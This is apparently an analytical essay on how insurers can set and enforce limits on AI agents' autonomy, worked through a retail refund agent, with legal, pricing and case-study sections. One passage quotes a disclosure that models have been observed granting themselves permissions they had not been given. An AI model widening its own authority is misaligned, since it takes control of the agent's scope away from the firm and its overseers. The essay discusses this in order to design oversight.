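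If a manager raises the ceiling to $1,000 and the agent then wrongly pays $900, the agent has stayed within its authority and no one had to approve the payment. An autonomy limit should still apply, because the retailer chose to take the additional risk.

Cowbell's trigger may already discourage some of this. Its cover for lost funds applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and failures of controls, so a retailer that raises the ceiling may lose its cover for ordinary mistakes between $100 and $1,000. But the trigger also includes inaccurate output, and customers' claims may be covered however much authority the agent had. A retailer could even gain cover by announcing a strict ceiling and never enforcing it, since every payment above the ceiling would then be an unapproved action. The policy should therefore count a ceiling only if the retailer has set it in the payment system.

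Some cases fall between the two. A vendor may change a default setting so that the agent asks for approval less often, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in August 2026. It seems fair to give the retailer a few days to notice and restore the old setting before treating the change as the retailer's own. An agent may also widen its own authority. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models have been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". The settings would then look as though the firm had delegated more, so coverage should depend on who made the change, which may be hard to prove afterward.

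### Choosing a consequence

Insurers have several ways to attach a consequence to a limit.

| Device | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to insure | The insurer turns away any retailer whose agent pays more than $1,000 alone | Does nothing about changes after the policy begins |
| Exclusion | The policy doesn't pay for refunds above $100 that the retailer let the agent make without approval | Broad wording can remove cover for unrelated losses |
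| Lower limit for a class of action | The policy pays up to $1 million for most losses, but only $25,000 for those from unreviewed emails | Small losses remain fully insured |
| Condition of cover | The retailer must spot-check one small refund in five | A brief lapse could cost the retailer a large claim |
| Duty to report a change | The retailer must tell the insurer before it raises the ceiling | Depends on the retailer's honesty, and on what the policy says about silence |

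An exclusion for unreviewed actions can make a firm more careful than it would be without insurance. With half of each loss insured and a flat premium, the retailer stopped checking its $8,000 hotel refunds because it paid $2.50 per refund with review and $2 without. If the policy excludes refunds that skip review, the retailer still pays $2.50 with review but the full $4 without. Review then saves it $1.50 per refund, compared with $1 for an uninsured retailer. This assumes the retailer expects the insurer to refuse claims for unreviewed refunds.

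Most AI exclusions don't work this way, because they remove cover however carefully the firm supervises its agent. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. It also contrasts broad exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output with narrower ones of claims "for" a particular loss. An autonomy limit should use the narrower wording. If the agent pays an unapproved refund and also puts another customer's address in the confirmation email, the limit should exclude the refund but not the privacy claim.

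National Law Review predicts that some insurers will exclude liability arising from breaches of AI governance policies. If these policies are the firm's own rules, the firm gains by writing vague ones, since a strict rule is easier to break. The insurer can avoid this by putting the limits on agent autonomy in the insurance policy.

Some AI policies already cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law. Zhu drafts a similar clause that limits cover to listed systems and functions, along with their approved tools and permissions. But Zhu warns that a clause this narrow could accidentally void cover whenever a vendor updates its model. The list should therefore describe what the agent may do, so that routine updates don't affect cover.

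Zhu suggests a policy condition requiring documented human confirmation "or equivalent approved control" for important transactions and messages. The quoted wording would let an insurer accept an automated check that has proved as good as a person. He advises giving customers a chance to correct trivial lapses rather than removing their cover. His reporting clause would require a firm to notify the insurer when it expands its agent's autonomy, connects the agent to new systems, removes an approval step, uses the agent for a different critical purpose or greatly increases the number of transactions.

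### What a breach does to the cover in England

The effect of a limit can depend on how the insurer words it and which country's law applies. English law treats some terms as *warranties*, in which the policyholder promises to do something or keep something true. Get Indemnity's *The Insurance Act 2015* explains that breaking a warranty could once free the insurer from liability permanently, even if the policyholder later remedied the breach. Under section 10 of the Act, a breach now suspends cover only while it lasts.

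Suppose the retailer warrants that staff will check one small refund in five, lets the rate fall to one in twenty in March, and restores it on 1 April. The insurer need not pay for a bad small refund in March, but must pay for one in May. It also need not pay for later losses that result from something that happened during the breach, which matters if nobody discovers the agent's mistake for months.

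Some warranties have a deadline, such as a promise to test the agent before 1 January. A retailer that tests it on 20 January has missed the deadline, but under section 10, as worded in i-law's *The Law of Insurance Warranties*, its cover can still resume if the risk becomes essentially what the retailer and insurer originally had in mind.

Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* applies to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. Suppose the retailer stops having a person approve large refunds, and the agent then emails a customer's address to a stranger. The insurer must pay, because approving refunds has nothing to do with emails. If the agent instead pays a wrong refund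 of $700, the insurer can refuse. It doesn't have to prove that a reviewer would have caught the mistake. According to the Act's official notes, it is enough that the breach could have had some bearing on the risk of that loss.

Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole, and Gurses (2018) treats the classification of terms as central to how the section works. An insurer could argue that "this policy covers a refund agent that pays no more than $100 alone" defines the whole risk. If that argument succeeded, a retailer that raised the ceiling might lose its cover for the misdirected email too. The argument would be much harder to make for "staff must approve refunds above $100", so that wording better suits an insurer that wants only to discourage wider authority.

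The insurer's remedy for a breach also depends on whether the term is a *condition precedent*, which the policyholder must meet before the insurer has to pay. If it is, the insurer can decline the claim. If it is a mere condition, the insurer can only claim damages. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* describes that remedy as of little use, because insurers rarely suffer a significant loss from the breach. Calling a term a condition precedent helps but doesn't settle whether it is one. In business insurance, the two sides can agree to stricter consequences than those in sections 10 and 11, as long as the wording is clear and the insurer draws attention to it before the contract begins.

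### What a breach does to the cover in New York

American insurance law varies by state. Under section 3106 of New York's Insurance Law, breaking a warranty defeats a claim only if the breach materially increases the risk of a loss that the policy covers. If the policy covers several kinds of loss, the policyholder loses cover only for those that the warranty relates to and whose risk the breach materially increased.

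In New York, the retailer that stopped approving large refunds would therefore probably keep its cover for misdirected emails, as it would in England. The results could differ for a small breach. Suppose the retailer raises its agent's refund limit from $100 to $110, and the agent wrongly pays $105. An English insurer could point out that the breach might have contributed to that loss. A New York court might well find that the extra $10 did not materially increase the risk, and make the insurer pay. An insurer that sells across the United States would need to check its wording state by state.

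### A sample schedule for the refund agent

The schedule below applies these steps to the retailer. The figures are invented, and an insurer would need a lawyer to turn the schedule into contract terms.

| What the agent does | Limit on its authority | Human review | If the retailer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads orders and drafts replies | None | None | No effect |
| Sends routine replies | No addresses or bank details | One in 20 before sending | Policy pays at most $25,000 for resulting claims |
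| Sends replies with addresses or bank details | May only prepare them | An employee approves each one | No payment for claims over unapproved messages |
| Pays refunds of up to $100 | $200 per customer in 30 days and $10,000 a day in total | One in five, chosen at random, before payment | Policy pays at most $5,000 for that month's small refunds |
| Handles refunds from $100 to $5,000 | May only prepare them | An employee approves each one | No payment for unapproved refunds |
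| Handles refunds above $5,000 | May only prepare them | Two employees approve each one | No payment for refunds without both approvals |
| Changes bank details, deletes records or exports customer data | Forbidden | Not applicable | No payment for losses from access that the retailer gave the agent |

The last column applies only when the retailer widens the agent's authority or neglects its own checks. If the agent gets past a working control, the policy pays as usual.

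The retailer must give 14 days' notice before it raises a limit, reduces review, connects the agent to another system or replaces the model. The insurer must answer within that time, and until it agrees, it pays claims under the old limits. If the retailer discovers an unplanned change, such as a new default from its vendor, it has two working days to report the change and five to reverse it, and keeps full cover in the meantime. Routine updates to the same model need no notice.

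The insurer measures spot checks over a calendar month, so one busy afternoon doesn't put the retailer in breach. With about 3,900 small refunds a month, staff would need to check 780.

The $100 ceiling is far below the $5,333 that the earlier calculation would justify. That figure depends on an assumed error rate of one in 2,000 refunds, but neither the retailer nor the insurer knows the agent's real error rate when the retailer first buys cover.

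### Limits go out of date

A ceiling that suits one model may be much too low for a more accurate one. Keeping the old ceiling would waste the retailer's money and might lead its managers to ignore the limits.

Insurers can answer this objection by relaxing limits in stages. Bengio and colleagues recommend easing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They also want deployers to decide in advance when to expand or restrict an agent's autonomy. An insurer could write those conditions into the policy, so the retailer knows what it must show to get a higher ceiling.

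We can estimate how much evidence that would take. A check on a $500 refund costs $2, so it pays for itself only if checks find a bad refund at least once in every 250. If staff check *n* refunds and find nothing wrong, we can be about 95% confident that they would find fewer than three in *n* over the long run. To justify letting the agent pay $500 alone, staff would therefore need 750 checks in a row without finding a bad refund. In general, the number needed is

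*n* = 3 × *L* ÷ *c*

where *L* is the proposed ceiling and *c* is the cost of a check. The retailer handles 80 refunds a week between $100 and $500, so it could collect this evidence in a little over nine weeks.

Raising the ceiling to $5,000 would require 7,500 clean checks. The retailer handles only 20 refunds a week above $500, so this would take more than seven years, and the retailer would replace the model long before then. Staged relaxation can therefore keep limits up to date for small, frequent actions, but not for large, rare ones. For those, the insurer could also test the agent on thousands of past orders, though these won't include fraud methods invented later.

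When the retailer replaces its model, the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform, so the agent should go back a stage until staff have checked enough of its work. The insurer should also have someone other than the retailer's reviewers recheck a sample of the approved refunds. Otherwise the retailer could get a higher ceiling by having its reviewers check less carefully, since they would then find fewer mistakes.

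*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing each action individually against a reserve of capital, which is much finer-grained than using fixed stages.

### Firms can split transactions

A hotel returns 80 lamps that cost $100 each. Two employees should approve the $8,000 refund, but if the agent refunds the lamps one at a time, every payment is within its ceiling. Staff would spot-check about 16 of them, and each would look like an ordinary $100 refund. A manager who finds approvals slow might set the agent up this way deliberately, but it could also happen unintentionally because some order systems process returns item by item.

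The insurer can largely prevent this by limiting totals as well as single payments. In the sample schedule, the agent could refund only two of the hotel's lamps before it reached the $200 limit and had to send the rest to staff. The daily total limits the damage if a fraudster spreads claims across many customer accounts. Both totals should cover all of the retailer's agents together, because otherwise the retailer could divide the payments among them. They should also apply whatever the reason for the split, because the insurer would struggle to prove that a manager meant to avoid review.

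Some honest customers will reach the limit on total refunds and wait longer for their money, and staff will have more refunds to approve. A retailer with many repeat customers might reasonably ask for a higher limit per customer and accept more spot checks in return.

### Strict terms may drive firms to go without cover

A retailer that finds the schedule too restrictive may not buy the policy. If it stays uninsured, it pays for all of its agent's mistakes, so it has a good reason to check the hotel refunds. The insurer would lose some premium, but the agent would not become more dangerous.

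The objection is much stronger when an agent can cause other people more harm than its owner could pay for. The owner then has little reason to prevent the harm, and without insurance the victims would get little compensation. For these agents, an insurer that insists on perfect compliance may do more harm than one that accepts imperfect limits and stays involved.

Firms that can't get suitable cover might also use agents less. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that a lack of insurance could hold back AI more than it held back earlier technology covered by cyber insurance. It also notes that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let underwriters control risk as well as price it. An insurer that is the only one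 to limit autonomy may therefore lose customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. But those competitors would tend to attract the firms with the least restricted agents, and may become stricter once the claims arrive.

An insurer can lose fewer customers by reserving exclusions for serious breaches. For missed spot checks, the sample schedule only lowers the payout. The insurer can also offer a higher ceiling on what the agent may pay alone, in return for a higher premium. A retailer that saves $160 a week in wages by letting its agent pay up to $500 alone would probably accept a somewhat higher premium, but might leave if the insurer refused to raise the ceiling.

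## Setting premiums and deductibles so that human review still pays

If an insurer charges too little extra premium for a higher ceiling, the retailer will let the agent pay refunds that staff should check, but if it charges too much, the retailer will pay for checks that cost more than they save. The insurer could instead keep the premium flat and leave more of each loss with the retailer, through a deductible or through *coinsurance*, under which the insured firm pays a fixed share of every loss.

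### A surcharge for unchecked refunds

When insurance covered half of each $8,000 loss at a flat premium, the retailer saved 50 cents per hotel refund by dropping its $2 check, while the insurer paid $1.50 more. If the insurer adds that $1.50 to the premium for each unchecked refund, dropping the check no longer saves the retailer money.

| Average per $8,000 refund | Cost of check | Retailer's share of losses | Premium | Retailer's total |
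|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium, checked | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Flat premium, not checked | none | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Rated premium, checked | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Rated premium, not checked | none | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

Under the rated premium, the retailer's average cost is $3 with the check and $4 without it, exactly as if it had no insurance.

This retailer would keep checking if the surcharge were above 50 cents. But a firm whose checks cost $2.80 would need a surcharge of more than $1.30, and it takes the full $1.50 to preserve every check worth making. A surcharge of $3 would be too high, because a firm would then pay $4 for a check that prevents only $3 of loss.

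In the notation of the review formula, the fair surcharge is *s* × *q* × *p* × *L*, the amount by which the insurer's expected payout rises when nobody checks. A check saves the retailer (1 − *s*) × *q* × *p* × *L* in its own losses. Avoiding the surcharge as well brings the retailer's saving to *q* × *p* × *L*, the whole loss that the check prevents.

The surcharge should grow with the refund, at about 19 cents for every $1,000 the agent pays without a check. A single fee of $1.50 for every unchecked refund would be simpler, but the retailer would check every refund above about $2,667, half the efficient ceiling of $5,333.

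A surcharge that grows this way still allows useful delegation. Suppose again that the retailer has 1,000 refunds a year between $1,000 and $5,333, and its owner stops checking them. She saves $2,000 in wages and pays about $590 in surcharges and about $590 for the retailer's share of the extra losses, for a net gain of about $820. She would keep checking the year's 200 larger refunds. That improves the combined result for retailer and insurer by about $200 a year, which would not pay for much auditing. For a firm this small, a rated premium makes sense only if the insurer can get the records cheaply.

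### Deductibles and coinsurance under a flat premium

If the insurer charges a flat premium, the retailer's only financial incentive to have people review refunds is its own share of each loss. A deductible and coinsurance can leave the retailer with a similar share of one hotel refund but lead it to check very different refunds.

With a $5,000 deductible on each loss, the retailer never pays more than $5,000 for a bad refund, so a check saves it at most about $1.88. Each check costs $2, so the retailer stops checking refunds altogether. With a $6,000 deductible, a check on a refund of $6,000 or more saves it $2.25. The retailer bears smaller losses in full, so it keeps checking every refund above $5,333, as it would without insurance.

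If *D* is the deductible, a check is worth its cost to the retailer only if

*c* < *q* × *p* × (the smaller of *L* and *D*)

The refund and the deductible must therefore each exceed *c* ÷ (*q* × *p*), which is $5,333 here. Under coinsurance, by contrast, each increase in cover raises the ceiling.

| Terms | Retailer's share of an $8,000 loss | Smallest refund it would check |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $8,000 | $5,333 |
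| Flat premium, $5,000 deductible | $5,000 | none |
| Flat premium, $6,000 deductible | $6,000 | $5,333 |
| Flat premium, 75% coinsurance | $6,000 | $7,111 |
| Flat premium, 50% coinsurance | $4,000 | $10,667 |
| Rated premium, 50% coinsurance | $4,000 | $5,333 |

The $6,000 deductible gives the retailer a reason to keep checking refunds, but the insurer then pays only $2,000 of a bad hotel refund. This suits a firm that can absorb a $6,000 loss and is mainly worried about much larger ones. The deductible can be lower if a bad refund also has uninsured costs. If staff time and other consequences cost the retailer $1,500 per bad refund, a deductible just above $3,833 is enough to keep the check on hotel refunds worthwhile.

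For very large refunds, coinsurance works better than a deductible. Suppose a second employee can check a refund for $2 and catches three in four of the bad ones that the first employee missed. Without insurance, the second check pays for itself on refunds above about $21,333. With a $6,000 deductible, the second check saves the retailer at most 56 cents on average, however large the refund. With 50% coinsurance, it becomes worthwhile at about $42,667. An insurer that covers large payments could combine the two, with a $6,000 deductible and 50% coinsurance on the rest of the loss. The retailer would then use the first check on refunds of at least $5,333 and add the second at about $36,667.

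The deductible's effect also depends on whether it applies per refund, per event or per year. Suppose a software fault sends 50 hotel refunds, totaling $400,000, to the wrong accounts. If the policy treats them as one event with one deductible, the retailer pays $6,000, or 1.5% of the loss. If the deductible applies to the year's total losses, one bad hotel refund uses it up, and the retailer pays nothing toward further losses until the policy renews. The calculations above hold only if the deductible applies to each refund separately, which few firms that fear a batch of errors would accept. Coinsurance avoids this problem because the retailer pays its share of every dollar lost.

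### What the insurer has to know

The deductible and the surcharge both depend on *p*, the chance that a refund is bad, and *q*, the share of bad refunds that staff catch, but the insurer doesn't know either number.

| Bad refunds | Share that staff catch | Deductible needed to preserve checks | Fair surcharge on an unchecked $8,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | above $2,667 | $3.00 |
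| 1 in 2,000 | 75% | above $5,333 | $1.50 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | above $8,000 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 75% | above $10,667 | $0.75 |

Misjudging the error rate does more damage with a deductible than with a surcharge. Suppose the insurer thinks one refund in 1,000 is bad when the true rate is one in 2,000. It might set a deductible of $3,000, and the retailer would stop checking refunds altogether. With a surcharge, it would charge twice the fair rate, and the retailer would check refunds of about $3,556 or more. That wastes some wages but keeps the important checks. If the insurer instead thought one refund in 4,000 was bad, its surcharge would be half the fair rate, and the retailer would check refunds of about $7,111 or more. An insurer that is unsure of the error rate should therefore use a surcharge, or set the deductible well above the level its best estimate suggests.

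A surcharge also works better than a deductible on managers who trust their agent too much. A manager who wrongly believes that only one refund in 4,000 is bad would drop the check on hotel refunds if the retailer had no insurance or a $6,000 deductible. With half cover and the $1.50 surcharge, she would keep the check because she would expect it to save 75 cents in the retailer's own losses and $1.50 in premium. She sees the surcharge on every bill, whereas a deductible matters only after a rare loss. Head office can also charge the bill to the department that decides how many refunds to check.

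The insurer can set either term without knowing *p* and *q* separately, because only their product matters. This is the rate at which checks catch bad refunds, which the retailer's own records should show. The basic premium for checked refunds does require a separate estimate of the bad refunds that staff miss. For hotel refunds, the rate is about one catch in 2,667 checks. Estimating it to within about 20% would take 25 catches, or about 67,000 checks. The retailer handles about 1,000 refunds above $500 a year, so it would need about 67 years to supply that many. A hundred similar retailers could together supply them in about eight months.

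By then, some of them may have replaced their models. Trout and colleagues argue that actuarial models of AI agents will always lag behind the technology, and recommend that insurers base prices partly on an agent's safeguards and its scores on performance tests. Such tests could show how often an agent makes mistakes on past orders, but not how well the retailer's staff catch those mistakes. The same report cites one survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys' questions differed, but the results hint that underwriters may assume better review than their customers have.

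### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The refund arithmetic assumes that firms respond to a risk-rated premium. The best evidence that they do comes from *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), a study of underground fuel tanks at American gas stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay to clean up a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund that paid for cleanups. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 per tank a year, however old or leaky the tank was, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

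By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to buy private insurance, priced according to risk. One large insurer's 2004 rates ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. After a leak, the insurer raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

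These prices could change an owner's decision in the same way as the surcharge on unchecked refunds. By the study's calculation, a station that replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums. Spending the money a year sooner would cost it about $2,700, so replacing the tanks early would save money overall. Under a state fund, it would save nothing on its fee.

Yin and his co-authors compared leaks at all registered sites in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

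| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. The study estimates that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

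Adverse selection is unlikely to explain the result, because every owner had to have coverage and nearly all used the subsidized state fund where there was one. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it may have had more room to improve when federal rules required owners in every state to upgrade or close substandard tanks by the end of 1998. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.50. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 0.94 leaks per 100 sites, or 14% of the starting rate. The evidence that private insurance reduced leaks is fairly convincing, but the size of the reduction depends on how one thinks Michigan would have changed anyway.

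Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because an unreported leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors test the ground whenever an owner removes a tank. The study had no direct records of maintenance, and many tanks in the Illinois data lacked an installation date. Yin and colleagues ask others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

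The study is especially useful for AI insurance because it compares flat prices with risk-based prices among firms that all have cover. Underwriters face that same choice, whereas most studies of drivers compare people with more and less insurance. However, private insurers also made other changes, such as refusing to cover some old tanks, so pricing may not explain all of the improvement.

About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout and leaked less, and the other half came from the closure of leak-prone stations. Similarly, if a rated premium for AI agents reduced losses, part of the reduction might come from some firms switching off their worst agents rather than from more careful checking.

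Tanks are also easier to rate than agents. An insurer can learn a tank's age and number of walls once and rely on them for years, and engineers understand why old steel corrodes. A manager can raise an agent's ceiling in minutes, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how often agents fail. But a firm can resume checking refunds much more cheaply than a station can dig up its tanks, so it might respond faster to a change in premiums.

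Insurance pricing may also work where other incentives fail. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines after a leak do too little to make small firms careful, because those firms can avoid paying by going bankrupt, but that insurance can still lead to efficient care. This would matter most for AI agents that can do more harm than their owners could pay for.

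### Pricing each task from the agent's log

An insurer could go further and price every task from a log of what the agent did, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes. Its method scores each step by how hard it would be to reverse. Reading a file scores 0, sending an email 0.8, a completed payment 0.9 and a permanent deletion 1. The method multiplies each step's score by another for other features, such as how far the damage could spread. It then converts the scores for the whole task into a chance of failure, and multiplies that by an assumed loss for that type of customer, after applying the deductible and policy limit.

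In one worked example, a coding agent repairs a program and then changes a company's live database. The estimated chance of failure is about 5% while the agent reads files, 6% after it edits the program, and 23% when it changes the database. The database change accounts for nearly all of the price, so an insurer or the firm would know where a human check might be worth paying for.

The paper tests the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. When the insurer charged everyone using the same AI product one price, that price differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from the logs cut the average error to $569. Flat pricing made low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones, so in the simulation the low-risk customers left and the flat price rose. A flat premium could have the same effect on careful retailers. If half of an insurer's customers checked their hotel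 refunds and half did not, the insurer would have to charge $1.25 per refund to break even, and the careful firms would pay that for cover worth 50 cents.

The simulated improvement is probably weak evidence of how well the method would price real agents. The simulation generated each task's log from the same hidden chance of failure that it used to calculate the true loss, so the log was bound to predict the loss well. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the method's scores ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar amounts are also invented. In the simulation, a financial task has a 15% chance of failure and an average loss of about $501,000 when it fails. That is an expected loss of about $75,000 per task, and no sensible firm would run such an agent, with or without insurance.

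Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, which the paper measures as the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks (*CVaR95*). Reducing these losses required stopping some tasks or having someone check them before they did any damage.

To test this, the paper applied its loss rules to 1,000 real coding tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of recorded work by coding agents. It compared three ways to choose which tasks to check.

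| How to choose tasks for checking | Share of tasks checked | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous types of action, such as deletions | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Recommendations from a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Expected saving on claims exceeds the cost of a check | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The paper estimates that the last method would have reduced the worst losses by 72% compared with no checks, and matched the AI panel with fewer than half as many interventions. The tasks were already complete, so the paper used assumed losses and an assumed success rate to calculate what checks would have saved. It also seems to have used the same loss estimates to choose tasks and to judge the result, which favors the last method over the other two. Experts who examined 300 of the paper's labels accepted 295 unchanged, but the paper notes that this doesn't confirm the dollar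 amounts.

The paper uses these results to argue against routine human review. It says firms keep a person in the approval process partly so that somebody is accountable, even when the check prevents little loss. It recommends that firms rely on insurance for most mistakes and reserve human review for tasks where it prevents more loss than it costs. This is essentially the reasoning behind the retailer's $5,333 ceiling, and it is sound if the estimates are good. But the number of checks depends heavily on their price. The paper assumes that a check costs between $20 and $220, compared with the retailer's $2. At $80 per check, the retailer would let the agent handle any refund below about $213,000 without human review.

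The rule for choosing tasks is also flawed because it compares the cost of a check only with the expected saving on claims, which leaves out the part of the loss that the firm bears. If half of the $8,000 hotel refund is insured, a $2 check reduces the expected loss by $1.50 for the insurer and $1.50 for the retailer. Under the rule, the insurer would not require the check, even though it costs less than the $3 the two of them would save. An insurer that uses logs to decide when to require review should count the whole loss.

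The finding that price leaves the worst losses unchanged also depends on the paper's model of customers, who can buy the insurance or leave but don't change how they use their agents in response to its price or cover. The paper lists insured firms using agents for riskier work as a problem for contracts to address, but does not simulate it. Its results therefore don't show whether cover leads firms to delegate more, or whether a rated premium would stop them. In the refund example, by contrast, the premium reduces losses because the retailer resumes its checks to avoid the surcharge.

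### When a lower price rewards delegation

If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the employees it replaces, a premium based on risk should be lower when the agent does the work. In an early example from car insurance, the American insurer Lemonade (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was engaged, citing "significantly reduced risk".

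Lemonade's offer began in Arizona, with Oregon to follow. With the customer's permission, Lemonade gets data from the car that separates miles driven by the software from miles driven by a person, and it charges its normal rate for the latter. According to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, the insurer also takes account of which version of the software the car is running, so the price can change when the software does, even before the policy renews. Trout and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, with model providers helping insurers track how much their customers use the agents.

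The safety evidence is weaker than the discount suggests. Lemonade's *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* supports its claim with Tesla's own figures, which include one-seventh as many major collisions. If all crashes fell by the same proportion, the fair discount on their cost would be about 86%, so Lemonade seems not to accept those figures in full. Electrek notes that nobody has peer-reviewed Tesla's data, that the US road safety regulator has investigated crashes involving the software, and that Tesla's own insurance arm offers a discount of at most 10%.

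Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said the discount reflects a driver using the technology, "not that technology driving by itself". Lemonade therefore bases the price on human supervision, but it applies the discount to every mile driven with the software engaged.

Suppose the retailer's employees handled hotel refunds alone before it had an agent, and got one in 1,000 wrong. With half of each loss insured, the fair premium would be $4 per refund for employees alone, $2 for the agent alone, and 50 cents for the agent with a check. An insurer that copied Lemonade might offer 50% off whenever the agent handles a refund. The retailer would then pay $2 whether or not anyone checked, and would again save 50 cents by dropping the check. To reward delegation without discouraging review, the insurer needs to offer one discount for using the agent and a further discount for checking its work.

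The insurer would also have to be careful about which refunds it compared. If Tesla drivers mostly turn on the driving software when the roads are easy, those miles would have fewer crashes whoever was driving. Similarly, a retailer's staff are likely to check the refunds that look suspicious and let the agent pay the rest, so the unchecked refunds might produce fewer claims than the checked ones. An insurer that set its prices from those claims would then give a discount for not checking.

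## Checking that limits are kept, and whether insurers will enforce them

A discount for checking refunds works only if the insurer can tell which refunds staff checked. Usually only the retailer knows this, so it can save money by reporting checks that nobody made. An insurer has several ways to find out, but each costs money, and an insurer competing for customers may decide not to use them.

### What an insurer can look at

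The cheapest way to check limits is to have the policyholder fill in a questionnaire about how much the agent may pay without staff approval and how many refunds staff check. Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer such forms incorrectly, either because they misunderstand the question or intend to deceive. Even a true answer soon goes out of date, since a retailer that reports a $100 ceiling in January can raise it in February.

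The best questions have answers that someone can verify. Almost any retailer would say yes if asked whether staff review large refunds. Asking whether the payment system can release a refund above $100 without a second person's login leaves less room for a vague answer, and an auditor could test the answer in minutes.

Trout and colleagues also suggest asking who manages the firm's AI risk and whether that person can explain basic safeguards. One of their examples is the *rule of two*, under which an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: handle input from untrusted sources, read private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes. The refund agent does all three when it reads a customer's email, looks up the order and pays. Requiring human approval for large refunds removes the third, and a manager who knows the rule will understand why that approval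 matters.

Permission records show what the agent is able to do, even if the manager believes otherwise. The insurer can compare the ceiling in the policy with the one in the payment system. A snapshot taken at renewal would miss a ceiling that the firm raised for the December rush and then lowered, so the insurer should ask for the history of changes. Even with that history, the insurer could miss a second agent that nobody listed.

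Trout and colleagues say that action logs, which record what the agent did, can also show whether the steps that require a person's approval are working as designed. They want insurers to get this information from cloud companies and model providers, which already hold much of it. Those records would be harder for the retailer to alter than its own. But a model provider that sees the agent ask for approval may not see what the employee did next in the retailer's own system.

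An audit can compare the rules, the settings and the logs with what staff do. Trout and colleagues recommend a full audit every year and tests of the agent's performance about every quarter, with time for the firm to fix problems before the auditor returns. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of labor. Cyber insurers have cut the cost of checking smaller customers by automatically scanning their systems from outside. Such a scan can't show a refund agent's limit, so the retailer would have to share internal records.

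| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What managers say the limits are | False answers and later changes | A little staff time each year |
| Permission records | What the agent is able to do | Unlisted agents, and how carefully staff review | Low once the insurer has access |
| Action logs | What the agent did, and which actions went to a person | Whether that person looked before approving | Setup, storage and some loss of privacy |
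| Audit | Whether rules, settings and practice agree | Changes after the auditor leaves | Specialists' time, again and again as the agent changes |

An auditor can examine a random sample of refunds instead of every one. If staff skip one check in ten and the logs show it, a sample of 30 refunds will include at least one skipped check about 96% of the time. That falls to about 26% if staff skip only one in a hundred, but so few missed checks would cost the insurer little.

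### Travelers v. International Control Services

A cyber insurance dispute shows what can happen when a firm answers a questionnaire incorrectly. In March 2022, the president of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, signed an application that said the firm used multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). The insurer Travelers issued a policy that began on 4 April, and the firm suffered a ransomware attack in May.

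According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that the firm had claimed to use multifactor authentication for administrators' access but used it only on its firewall. Travelers said it discovered this while investigating the attack and would not have sold the policy if it had known. In July it asked a federal court to rescind the policy, or cancel it as though it had never existed.

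In late August, the firm and Travelers agreed that the policy was void from the start and would pay no claims (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court then entered judgment for Travelers, according to the insurance broker Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. Because the firm agreed to this, the case doesn't establish how wrong an answer must be before a court will cancel a policy against the policyholder's wishes.

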